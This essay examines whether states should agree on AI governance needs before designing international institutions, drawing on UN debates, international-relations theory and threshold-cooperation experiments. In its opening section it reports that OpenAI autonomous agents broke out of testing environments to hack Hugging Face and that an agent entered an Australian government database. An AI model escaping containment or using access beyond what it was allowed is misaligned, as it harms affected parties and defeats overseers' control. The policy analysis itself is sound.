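# Agreeing on Needs Before Designing Institutions: Does It Help or Delay International AI Governance?

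## What does it mean to agree on needs before designing an institution?

International AI governance is the patchwork of rules, forums and organisations through which states try to manage artificial intelligence together. In 2026 states still disagreed about which AI problems need international action and what kind of body should act. That November, a United Nations General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

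Some diplomats and scholars think states should settle which problems need joint action before they design a body to act on them. Others reply that this leads to years of talk while AI systems grow more capable. Much of the dispute is about what states would have to agree on before anyone drafts a charter.

### Problem, function, form

The owners of a block of flats may all accept that the roof leaks. This is agreement on a problem, and it commits them to very little. The people on the ground floor stay dry and may think the top floor should deal with the leak. If the owners also agree that someone must inspect the roof every spring and pay for repairs out of a common fund, they have agreed on a function, which is a task that someone must perform. They still have to decide who will perform it. They could elect a committee, hire a managing agent or ask the city, and the choice determines who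 votes, who pays, and who can order repairs over a neighbour's objection. When they make that choice, they agree on an institutional form, which is the body that performs the function, with its members, voting rule, budget and legal powers.

The same distinction applies to incident reporting for AI. In July 2026 a swarm of autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments and hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, cites both cases. Governments have certainly noticed AI. In September's General Debate, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

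There is some agreement on the function too. On 23 September Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the same meeting for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without a common definition, one state might count every agent that escapes a test while another counts only damage to outsiders, and nobody could add up their reports.

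"Incident reporting" could describe any of three arrangements, which differ in who receives the reports. A UN agency could collect them, much as the World Health Organization collects reports of disease outbreaks. An independent observatory could record them in a standard database, as Mulgan and others proposed in 2023 in one of the 49 proposals covered by the literature review *International AI Institutions*. Or the governments with the most at stake could report to each other; the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in 2026. But if those two countries reported only to each other, Australia would learn nothing unless one of them chose to pass the news on.

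Governments often talk past each other because they speak at different levels. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records examples from the General Assembly in September. Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention, which is an institutional form. South Korea's president wanted every country to share in AI's basic benefits, which is closer to a function, though he had a Global AI Hub in mind to do it. Pakistan backed calls to pace the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) but warned that pacing could become "a new form of gatekeeping". In Pakistan's view, then, a remedy for one country may create a problem for another. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij found disagreement on every level at once, with governments and companies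 differing about the risks, the safeguards, and who should set them.

### Three sequences

In a needs-first sequence, states agree on the problem and the tasks before they choose or create a body. In an institution-first sequence, some states create a body early and settle its priorities and membership later. In a parallel sequence, negotiators draft a body's powers while governments still debate its tasks, and each process changes the other.

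The three approaches differ in what happens when states cannot agree on a task. Under a needs-first approach, states wait to found the institution until they agree. Under an institution-first approach, they found it anyway and take the dispute to its early meetings, in the hope that it will be easier to settle there. Under a parallel approach, they delay only the disputed task, so they might open an incident database while still disagreeing about inspections. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested something close to a parallel approach at the Security Council. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, alongside work on systems to evaluate models and verify what states say about them.

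The UN's steps don't fit neatly into any of these. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building shared agreement. The UN created these bodies to produce the agreement that a strict needs-first sequence would require before creating them.

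### The advisory body's list

The most deliberate attempt to separate the functions of governance from the form of its institutions is *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), the interim report of the UN AI Advisory Body. The UN Secretary-General formed this group of experts from governments, companies, civil society and universities in October 2023. The report, published two months later, listed seven functions that international governance should perform but named no single body to perform them. It did point to existing organisations as sources of ideas, and it estimated how long each function might take to set up.

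| Function, in plain words | Existing bodies it mentioned | Possible set-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Review regularly where AI is heading, with its risks and benefits | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 6–12 months |
| Make national and regional rules fit together, on shared norms | UNESCO; the UN's telecommunications agency | 6–24 months |
| Develop common standards for safety and risk management | National AI safety institutes, joined in a network | 12–24 months |
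| Help countries and firms put AI to economic and social use | The anti-money-laundering body FATF; the bank-messaging network SWIFT | 12–24 months |
| Share talent, computing power, data and open models | The physics laboratory CERN; the fusion project ITER; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 12–24 months |
| Watch for dangers, report incidents, coordinate emergencies | IAEA; World Health Organization | 36 months |
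| Hold states and developers to norms, some perhaps binding | World Trade Organization; the UN's periodic human rights reviews | 24–36 months |

The members reviewed at least eleven organisations and concluded that AI has too many users and uses for an exact copy of any of them to work. They therefore planned to settle principles and tasks first, consult, and then turn to institutional options, an approach they called "form follows function". They also left open whether one institution or a network should carry out the work.

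The schedule also encouraged this approach. Under its terms of reference, the group was to produce a high-level analysis of options by the end of December 2023 and could address the functions, form and timelines of a new agency in a second report, due the following August. With about two months to work, it was unlikely to deliver a charter. Although its members put function before form in writing, they already expected a new body of some kind. They wrote that new coordinating and supervisory functions should go to "a new organizational structure" and that scientific uncertainty should not lead to "governance paralysis".

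The third column estimates only "possible" timeframes, which rise steeply with power. A panel that reviews evidence might take six months to a year, while enforcement, emergency response and verification might take three years each. Three years from publication is December 2026. The full General Assembly was due to take up the draft that had split its committee in that same month, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

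### Two meanings of consensus

In a 2024 written response to the UN AI Advisory Body, the US government called new UN mechanisms premature until states clearly understood, and agreed on, where existing UN agencies fall short. It preferred to strengthen those agencies. The Food and Agriculture Organization could look at AI and food, and the World Meteorological Organization at AI and weather. Read literally, this is a needs-first position, in which states agree on the gaps before they discuss a new body.

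By February 2026, under a different president, the US objection had changed. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios as saying in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." No list of agreed needs would overcome that objection. When a government asks for agreement on needs first, it is worth finding out whether it would accept an institution once someone had demonstrated the need, because if it would not, the order of the steps makes no difference.

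The American reply also uses the word "consensus" in two senses. It praised the "historic consensus" behind the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024. That consensus was procedural. Diplomats negotiated over wording for more than 40 hours, and the resolution then passed without a formal vote, as Mills (2026) noted in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. The reply later argued that a panel like the IPCC would struggle because AI research lacks the scientific consensus that climate research already had, meaning agreement among researchers about what is true.

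Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects. States can reach such a decision without sharing beliefs, because a text may be worded loosely enough for each to read its own meaning into it. Shared belief does not guarantee a decision either, since one state can block a text whose premises nearly everyone accepts. In November 2026 the United Kingdom said that the 79–57 vote showed the Russian draft lacked consensus. It was right, whether consensus means shared belief or the absence of formal objections, but the committee decides by majority, so the draft went forward. Under a consensus rule, any one of the 57 could have stopped it.

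States that want to agree on needs before designing an institution must already have a rule for deciding when they have agreed. This is a circular problem for needs-first advocates, because a voting rule is itself part of an institution's form. The rule that states borrow will also shape what counts as a need.

### Starting from a familiar organisation

Many proposals start from an organisation that people already know rather than from a list of needs. *International AI Institutions* sorts its 49 proposals under seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating national policies, enforcing standards and restrictions, responding to emergencies, conducting joint research, and sharing benefits or access. These overlap heavily with the UN group's list, since each model is more or less a function with a famous example attached. But a proposer who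 starts from a model has settled more of the design before the debate begins.

The IPCC, which reviews climate research for governments, is the most imitated scientific body. France and Canada envisioned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI in 2018, and the idea grew into the Global Partnership on AI. Ho and others later proposed a Commission on Frontier AI to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. Roberts objects that the IPCC followed almost two decades of multilateral assessments, so copying the panel without that preparation would reproduce only its visible part.

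The usual model for enforcement is the IAEA, best known for inspecting nuclear sites. It also helps states use nuclear technology, so it appears in two rows of the table above. "An IAEA for AI" could therefore mean inspectors with a legal right to enter a data centre, or a programme that shares computing power with poorer countries. Two governments could both endorse the phrase while wanting quite different things.

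Still, starting from a model has advantages. It gives negotiators a worked example with a budget, a staff and a voting rule, which a list of functions lacks, and ministers can explain it in a sentence. But it also rules out other answers early. Building a new institution on an old pattern is only one of five approaches that the review distinguishes. The others include regulating at home and letting the effects spill abroad, applying existing international law, and adapting existing organisations. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues for adaptation, reasoning that a single agency is unlikely to cope with problems that vary so much between fields. A needs-first process could reach the same conclusion and create no new body.

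### Five tests

Whether it helps to agree on needs first, or to design the institution first, depends on what counts as success. Five tests cover most of what people on both sides seem to want.

- Time to a working body: how long it takes from the first formal call for action until the body does its job, which may be well after the signing ceremony.
- Durability: whether the body outlives its first budget, its first mandate (the written authority that says what it may do and for how long) and a change of government in a major member state.
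- Authority: what it may demand of others, from nothing beyond attention to its reports up to entry to a site or payment of a penalty.
- Participation of the leading AI states: whether the United States and China above all join, and then cooperate.
- Coverage of severe risks: whether the mandate reaches the dangers that Bengio put to the Security Council, namely catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems.

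A body can do well on one of these and badly on the next, partly because improving one makes the others harder to achieve. States are less willing to join a body with more authority. In September 2026, by Mills's account, Finland and Norway led a declaration by 22 countries that called for mandatory testing of frontier systems before release and suggested an oversight body modeled on the IAEA. The United States, China and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Such a body would score high on authority and coverage, and very low on participation. The Global Dialogue has the opposite profile. The Center on International Cooperation observed that because it is open to every UN member, its members have difficulty agreeing on more than the lowest common denominator.

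Votes can also be misleading. The Russian draft won a majority, but its text was about non-military uses of AI in development, which leaves out much of what worries people about severe risk. Bodies with little authority are usually the quickest to set up, as the UN group's estimates suggest, and one that imposes few obligations may last for decades.

How much each test matters depends on the danger. Sixty willing states could do a good deal about biased hiring software without the United States or China. They could do much less about loss of control over a frontier model, because their inspectors would have very little to inspect if they could not enter the countries where companies train those models.

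## What are the arguments for and against settling needs first?

A needs-first sequence should keep states from founding an inspectorate that cannot enter the countries that matter. If they had agreed on the job beforehand, they would have seen the gap in time to wait for Washington and Beijing, or to pick a job they could do alone. The general argument runs like this:

1. A body fits its task only if its founders know the task.
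2. Founding choices are hard to undo, so a bad fit lasts.
3. States obey and fund what they helped to define.
4. Therefore early agreement on needs buys a more durable body.

Each of the three premises holds in a narrower form than the conclusion needs.

### Knowing the task

The idea that an institution's design should follow from its job goes back to functionalism, a theory of international cooperation that David Mitrany developed in the early 1940s, when governments were planning for the postwar peace. Mitrany wanted states to give joint agencies authority over particular practical jobs and leave the larger constitutional questions alone. A body that manages river traffic needs the states along the river as members, while one that tracks epidemics needs nearly every state, and states can set up either without first designing a world government. The planners of the United Nations took account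 of this theory when they set up its specialised agencies.

Mitrany's work does not fit easily with a case for long consultations, though. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) complained that reformers would sooner fight over a theory than "pull together on a problem". His approach requires only that the states with a stake in a particular job want it done before they start, not that 193 governments agree on everything a technology requires. *International functionalism and democracy*, a later defence of the idea, is more modest about the results. It argues that institutions still work best when their form and authority follow their function, but that specialised agencies do not escape political conflict.

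*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) made the link between problem and form more exact. It treats an institution as a negotiated answer to a specific problem, which may be difficult for several reasons. States may be tempted to cheat, or they may all want a deal but prefer different versions of it. They may be numerous, or very unequal. They may not know what their actions will lead to, what other states are doing, or what other states want. Sixteen conjectures connect these difficulties to five features of the institution: who belongs, how many issues it covers, how much it does centrally, who controls its decisions, and how easily members can change the rules. The table gives the conjectures that matter most for AI. The article does not discuss AI, so the examples in the right-hand column are an application of its theory.

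| Main difficulty | What states tend to build, on this theory | AI task where the difficulty is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Strong temptation to cheat | Small membership, linked issues, a strong central body | A cap on dangerous training runs |
| States prefer different versions of the deal | Broad membership, linked issues, flexible rules | Sharing computing power |
| Nobody knows what the consequences will be | Pooled research, vetoes, rules open to revision | Assessing risks |
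| States cannot see what others are doing | Central collection of information | Incident reports, verification |

The top two rows contradict each other on membership. Suppose a single AI agency had to enforce a cap on training runs and share out computing power. Enforcement would be easier in a small group, because each extra member might cheat, but sharing would be easier in a large one, because a member that loses in one exchange can gain in another. Koremenos and colleagues accept that no membership rule can solve both problems. Founders who chose the members before the task would have a fair chance of choosing the wrong ones, so the needs-first argument is strong on this point.

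It does, however, support agreeing on one task at a time. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, describe AI as a set of loosely connected problems, and see little reason for the people writing rules on autonomous weapons to coordinate with those writing risk-management standards for businesses. States could agree on what an incident database should do without first deciding whether it matters more than bias or job losses.

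The nature of the task may also explain less about institutions than the theory suggests. Roger (2016) argues in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* that changes in the problems states face are a "weak and incomplete" explanation for the spread of informal bodies. The AI debate gives this argument some support. In 2026 governments were looking at the same frontier models, yet Türkiye wanted a UN convention and the White House rejected global governance altogether. A better description of the task would probably not have resolved their disagreement.

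### Founding choices that stick

Germany and Japan have never managed to reverse the decision of 1944–45 that denied them permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council, even though economic power has shifted since then. Koremenos and colleagues use the case to explain why states fight so hard over the design of institutions. If the founders of an AI body gave special rights to the countries that lead in AI in 2026, a country that caught up in 2035 might be unable to gain the same rights.

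However, the same organisation has added members and specialised agencies throughout its life. Trade rules have also grown. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) left out several major sectors, and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), brought in agriculture and services. The countries that produce most patents also moved intellectual property there from a UN agency, because the WTO was better at enforcement. The IAEA opened in 1957, before its founders had settled the function for which people now want to copy it. Roberts and colleagues note that it gained substantial powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

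States seem to find it easier to give an institution a new task than to take away a member's vote, because a new task can offer something to every member, while a state losing a privilege can usually refuse. If so, founders should take the most care over membership and voting, which a list of agreed needs doesn't settle.

Founders can also plan for what they don't yet know. For the Antarctic Treaty's first thirty years, the parties consulted regularly and could change the agreement only by unanimous consent. They used this learning phase to add measures such as a ban on extracting resources. After that, any party could press for renegotiation under majority rule. Koremenos and colleagues expect arrangements like this wherever states are unsure about the future, as they are with AI.

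Revision gets harder as membership grows, though. Commodity agreements among forty or so countries are renegotiated much less often than monetary agreements among the seven countries of the G7, because each additional party makes the text harder to reopen. Ten states that found an AI body can reasonably expect to correct its mistakes later, but the 193 members of the UN cannot count on doing so. They therefore have more reason to get the design right at the start, but they also take longer to agree on it.

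### Taking part and complying

Governments resent rules that others wrote. Roberts and colleagues report that states that had no part in drafting earlier Council of Europe conventions refused to ratify them because they thought the process lacked legitimacy, and pushed for a UN process instead. The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute on its own in 2023, hoping to inform policy worldwide, but other countries showed little enthusiasm for it.

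Taking part does not reliably lead to compliance, however. All 193 member states of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. When Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the policy tools for putting it into practice, and the rest faced no penalty. The G20 countries also all endorsed fairness in AI. The European Union's approach to fairness in facial recognition involved bans, while China permitted systems that recognise ethnicity, in the name of social stability. Both had helped to define the principle and could say they were following it.

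Koremenos and colleagues explain compliance more simply, arguing that member states keep to rules that leave them better off over the long run and abandon the others. Taking part in the drafting helps if a state uses it to get a rule it can accept. Otherwise, a sense of ownership is unlikely to keep the state complying once the rule becomes burdensome.

A large contributor that helped define a body can still cut its funding if a new government takes a different view. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the UN's new AI bodies depend on contributions from member states, above all the United States, which was then reassessing its place in every international organisation. Exclusion therefore predicts resistance fairly well, and much better than inclusion predicts compliance or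 funding.

### Which comes first, the institution or the shared understanding?

Peter Haas, a political scientist who studied experts' influence on diplomacy, gives the best account of how early agreement might make cooperation last. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on the subject, Haas (1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, tests for judging evidence, and a practical aim. When ministers cannot tell which policy would serve their country, they turn to these experts. If the ministers of several countries get similar advice, their policies start to converge. The experts also take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. Cooperation can then persist even after the balance of power that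 first supported it has shifted.

This mechanism for durability starts with agreement among experts but works largely through institutions. Without the ministries and secretariats, the experts' shared view has much less influence on the next government. Koremenos and colleagues add that states often centralise research because they are uncertain, as they did in Antarctica, and that members of the International Monetary Fund rely on it for statistics on each other's payments. In those cases the institution supplies the common facts that a strict needs-first sequence would require before it was founded.

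Agreeing on the facts may not resolve political disagreement. Koremenos and colleagues cite a dispute over American beef from hormone-treated cattle, in which a WTO panel ruled that the hormones posed no threat to health. They consider the scientific question resolved, but the European Union kept its ban.

Haas also makes only modest claims. Contrary to Mitrany's hopes, earlier studies had found governments no more willing to give up autonomy in technical cooperation than in security, and less willing once they understood what they stood to lose politically. Haas writes that politics tends to decide the issue when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions. Even when experts agree, officials often do not consult them until there is a crisis.

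AI has had crises, such as when agents broke out of OpenAI's testing environments, but it has less of an epistemic community than the IPCC could draw on when it began. Roberts and colleagues describe a division between scholars who worry most about existential threats and others who worry about harms such as bias, and they see it reflected in the different priorities of the British and EU governments. People who favour settling needs first can cite this division as a reason to do the groundwork before founding anything ambitious, while those who favour founding early can reply that a standing panel is the way to do it. Haas's theory is compatible with both positions, but it gives no reason to think that waiting without any institution would create an epistemic community.

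### How the search for consensus causes delay

Suppose five governments are negotiating a rule on reporting AI incidents, with strictness scored from 0 (no rule) to 10 (developers report everything within a day and inspectors check). Their ideal scores are 9, 8, 6, 4 and 1, and each government prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. If the decision requires consensus, any one of them can block it. The government whose ideal is 1 prefers a rule below 2 to no rule, but prefers no rule to anything above 2. The agreed rule therefore can't be stricter than 2, although the other four governments want a rule of at least 4.

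The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious programme". If everyone must consent, the outcome cannot go beyond what the least willing party will accept. The other four can spend years trying to persuade the fifth or settle for 2, and diplomats often do the first and then the second.

According to Koremenos and colleagues, states especially want vetoes when they cannot foresee how a decision will affect them, because a veto protects them from surprises. A needs-first process takes place before anyone has settled what the problem is, when governments are most likely to insist on a veto and so slow the process down. The difficulty remains after a body is founded if its members keep the veto. For example, governments in the IPCC, which is nearly forty years old, have argued at session after session over the timetable for its next reports.

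A reluctant government may agree if it gets something in return. Underdal's law assumes that states judge each measure on its own merits, so trading one measure for another can produce a more ambitious agreement than the law predicts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did this by offering peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. For AI, the obvious exchange is to offer access to computing power and training to states that accept safety rules. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry (2024) observed that many UN members cared more about the benefits of AI than about the safety questions that fill policy discussions in richer countries.

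Trading makes the agenda longer. If the government at 1 accepts a rule of 5 in return for a subsidised data centre, the government at 4 will want something too. Koremenos and colleagues list the costs of linking issues as extra bargaining, more opportunities for one party to hold up the deal, and the risk that failure on one issue prevents agreement on the others. A wider agenda can therefore lead to a more ambitious agreement that takes longer to reach, or to a much longer negotiation that ends without one.

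A longer agenda also contains more unanswered questions, and a government that dislikes where the talks are going can ask for answers before it commits. The request is hard to refuse because it is often reasonable. Governments have reasons to misrepresent what they want, and sincere doubters and stallers both ask for another study, so other governments may not be able to tell them apart. If experts disagree, each side can find one to support it. Meanwhile, AI systems change, and a definition that took two years to negotiate may describe models that few people still use, which reopens the questions.

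Agreement on facts may still be useful. Koremenos and colleagues allow that uncertainty about consequences can sometimes make cooperation easier and sometimes harder, which experiments can test. The delay comes from combining open questions with a rule that lets one government treat them as a reason to stop.

### Getting round the veto

Hovi and Sprinz (2006) found a limit to Underdal's law that bears on the choice of sequence. The law assumes that if talks fail, each state goes its own way. In practice, an existing arrangement often continues instead. Suppose the five governments already run a reporting scheme with a strictness of 3. The government at 1 would like to weaken it, but the other four will not consent, so it stays at 3. The reluctant government's preferences and veto have not changed, but the result is stricter than the 2 it would have accepted when there was no scheme.

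A veto protects the status quo, so it can block the creation of an institution and, once one exists, block its abolition. This is probably the best argument for founding an institution early, but it depends on the founders having found a way to start without consensus, since they would never have established the institution under that rule. It also makes founding mistakes a more serious worry, because the veto would protect those too.

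Governments could start with majority voting. Hovi and Sprinz note that a number of international bodies already use some form of it. In the example, a simple majority would settle on 6, the preference of the government in the middle. If the outvoted government has no AI industry, the others lose little when it ignores the rule, but if it hosts the largest laboratories, the rule will not cover the companies it was written for.

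European states accepted more majority voting as the EU grew, and each gave up a veto because it gained from the others giving up theirs. This bargain is attractive when decisions recur and each member expects to win about as often as it loses. With restrictions on frontier AI, the same few countries would bear nearly all of the burden, so they would have less reason to accept it. Where contributions are very unequal, Koremenos and colleagues expect the large contributors to demand more control. The UN's founders gave the Security Council's permanent members a veto because they thought the UN could not do without those countries' troops and money, and the International Monetary Fund gives larger economies more votes. Giving the United States and China special rights in an AI body would keep them in it but restore two vetoes, and later entrants would find those rights hard to remove.

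Another option is to invite fewer states. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, considers Underdal's law "properly pessimistic" and would get round it by limiting key agreements to the most important countries. AI looks suited to this, since so few countries can build the most capable systems. Roberts and colleagues think a deal between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, which would require far fewer parties than health policy does, but they add that the three disagree about what to do. A small group has fewer vetoes, but it does not give its members a shared aim, and countries outside it may see the result as gatekeeping, as Pakistan warned in September.

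A smaller group can also set demanding conditions for joining. When a state has to meet such conditions, as WTO applicants do by changing their domestic rules first, joining shows that it means to cooperate. Membership reveals very little when joining is easy, and nearly every government can attend a global dialogue on AI without showing whether it would accept an inspection.

### Positions on AI

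Supporters of starting with functions disagree about whether new institutions are needed. The UN AI Advisory Body put functions first in 2023 and expected a new structure to follow. Kerry praised that starting point a year later but criticized the group's leaked final draft because, in his reading, it did not identify which risk-management functions nobody was already performing. He therefore saw no case for adding a UN body to the existing networks, and thought that like-minded groups such as the G7 moved faster than 193 states with different interests could. Roberts and colleagues similarly recommended in 2024 strengthening existing institutions and aligning them around goals set by an expert body, with new institutions as a secondary priority.

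Critics in 2025 and 2026 were more doubtful about the search for consensus itself. The AEI commentary, published after the UN launched its scientific panel and Global Dialogue, argued that representative bodies built to reach consensus are badly suited to fast-changing technology and may respond too late to an unexpected crisis. AEI also noted that the UN could not enforce anything these bodies decided. This criticism applies to the UN as a venue as much as to settling needs first, and it would also apply to a body that states had founded without first discussing needs.

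UN officials have made similar admissions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reported from Geneva in July that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among the UN's 193 members "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, thought binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. His colleague Bilel Jamoussi proposed international technical standards as the most practical starting point.

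The ITU adopted a standard in March 2025 for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind most AI products. Work like this can go ahead while governments disagree about treaties. But it still raises the argument about needs, because whoever writes a benchmark decides what counts as safe. A Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn the standard into a testing system. Roberts and colleagues have warned that civil society groups tend to stop contributing as regulatory proposals become more technical, because they lack the money and expertise to take part. If so, standards bodies may settle questions of value faster than diplomats partly because fewer people are there to object.

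Others wanted the UN to put less effort into declarations and more into infrastructure that would last beyond the meeting. Knight, who runs the Siegel Family Endowment, argued before the July meeting in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* that governments, companies and civil society already agree on the broad challenges. They want AI to be safe and trustworthy, and they do not want a few actors to hold all the power. Knight thinks they lack the means to act: networks in which regulators learn from each other, fast channels for reporting incidents, and independent capacity to evaluate models. Governments now depend on the companies they are trying to govern for much of their information.

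Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), of the non-governmental organisation AI Safety Asia, made more specific requests in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*. They wanted the first Dialogue to end with a short list of workstreams, a named and regionally balanced group of stewards, a reporting cycle, and a formal route for outside evidence. They also proposed a standing mechanism on catastrophic risks that could commission its own technical assessments. They wanted regulators, judges and auditors trained as well, because a country must be able to evaluate a frontier model to negotiate with the company that made it.

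Knight's claim that there is consensus on the challenges seems to conflict with the finding of Roberts and colleagues that there is little consensus on which problems come first. Both can be right, because almost nobody opposes trustworthy AI, but that agreement does not settle whether a finance ministry should pay for evaluators or data centres. Funding infrastructure forces that choice, since a budget has to specify what it will buy. So the critics still face the question of what is needed, but people can answer it one project at a time.

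Bąk and colleagues still accept that states support what they helped to define. They would judge the result by whether the communities with the most at stake helped design it, and they want Asian and other under-represented governments to shape the definition of risk rather than inherit it. Such broad participation takes time.

How long a project takes to start depends on whose permission it needs. A foundation and a few willing regulators could start one of Knight's learning networks this year. Governments would have to agree on a mandate for the standing mechanism on catastrophic risk, and those whose companies build frontier models would have more reason than most to object.

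## Do states cooperate more once the facts are agreed?

The needs-first sequence spends the early years building a shared understanding of the risk, in the hope that governments that object to an AI body today will drop their objections once they accept the facts. Economists have tested this idea in laboratory experiments and formal models, mostly with climate change in mind. The results depend on which facts people share. Cooperation improves a great deal when people know exactly where a danger begins, but knowing who will gain from a treaty can stop states from signing it.

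### Ten students and 150 poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten, without mentioning climate change. Each student received €31, of which €20 was a reserve against losses. Students could spend the other €11 on poker chips for a joint project: ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip that anyone in the group contributed. If the group contributed too few chips, every player lost a larger sum, which stood for a catastrophe. The €0.10 chips alone could not prevent this loss.

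Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw these figures, and none were binding. After practice rounds with other partners, each group played once for real money. Ten groups played each of four versions.

| What players did not know | Loss per player | Chips needed | Average chips given | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €15 | 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
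| Size of the loss | €10–20 | 150 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Number of chips needed | €15 | 100–200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | €10–20 | 100–200 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups reached it, and each of the two failures came from one player giving far less than expected. When they did not know it, all 20 groups fell short. A spinning wheel picked the threshold after everyone had contributed, but 16 of those groups had given too little to reach any threshold it could have picked. The other four had at most a 20% chance of reaching it.

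The prices explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players have each given 15 chips. Giving 15 chips would cost the tenth player €6, while keeping them would cost €15.75 (the €15 loss plus €0.75 from the project). Even a selfish player therefore contributes, as long as the others can be trusted to do the same. Economists call this a coordination game. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that under these conditions "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

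If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip after the first 100 cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. The project adds another €0.05, so a player gets back €0.20 from buying an expensive chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had contributed.

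Uncertainty about the damage did not have this effect, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €6 cost of helping to prevent it. If the smallest loss had been €2, an optimistic player might have kept the money. So the finding that uncertainty about damage is harmless holds only when everyone accepts that the damage would cost more than preventing it.

Players who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged at least as much as the others. On average, they proposed a group total of about 166 chips, compared with about 150 in the other games, and each pledged nearly 16 but gave fewer than 8. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98% of those who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged. The theory predicted that players who did not know the threshold would give nothing, but they gave more than that, and more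 than a third bought exactly the ten cheap chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, in which governments accepted a 2°C limit on warming and then pledged cuts that almost guaranteed they would miss it. Although the governments had agreed on a need and a number, nobody could say that catastrophe began at 2°C, so a country that fell a little short had no particular reason to expect disaster.

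### How precise would the facts have to be?

Research can narrow uncertainty about a threshold without increasing cooperation. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the theory that cooperation appears quite suddenly once uncertainty falls below a certain level. No group avoided catastrophe when players knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, or when that range was cut to a fifth of its width, 140 to 160. At 145 to 155, 40% of groups avoided it, compared with 80% when players knew the exact threshold.

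Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the test in a game closer to real diplomacy. Groups of six at the University of Western Australia played ten rounds, so players could see whether others kept their word and respond. Each player had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 a round. If a group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone in it lost 90% of their remaining money. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss when the threshold was known to be $120, but a 42% chance when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Uncertainty still did harm, but much less than in the one-shot game.

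Some groups received better information before the sixth round. Groups told that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 had a 38% chance of reaching it, compared with 42% for groups that received no news. Groups told that it lay between $108 and $132 had a 61% chance. With only ten groups per version, that improvement could be luck, although these groups clearly gave more in the later rounds than the groups that received no news. They gave $124 on average, and only two of the ten reached the $132 that would have guaranteed meeting the threshold, though it would have cost each player less than $2 more than the average.

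This is mildly discouraging for a needs-first sequence, because scientists may have to do a lot of work before it changes anyone's behaviour, and they could finish late. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the best way to locate a threshold is to approach it, by which time it may be too late to stop. In AI policy this problem is called the evidence dilemma, because acting early means acting on weak evidence, while waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. Even vague knowledge has some value. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work by Barrett and Dannenberg in which people contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

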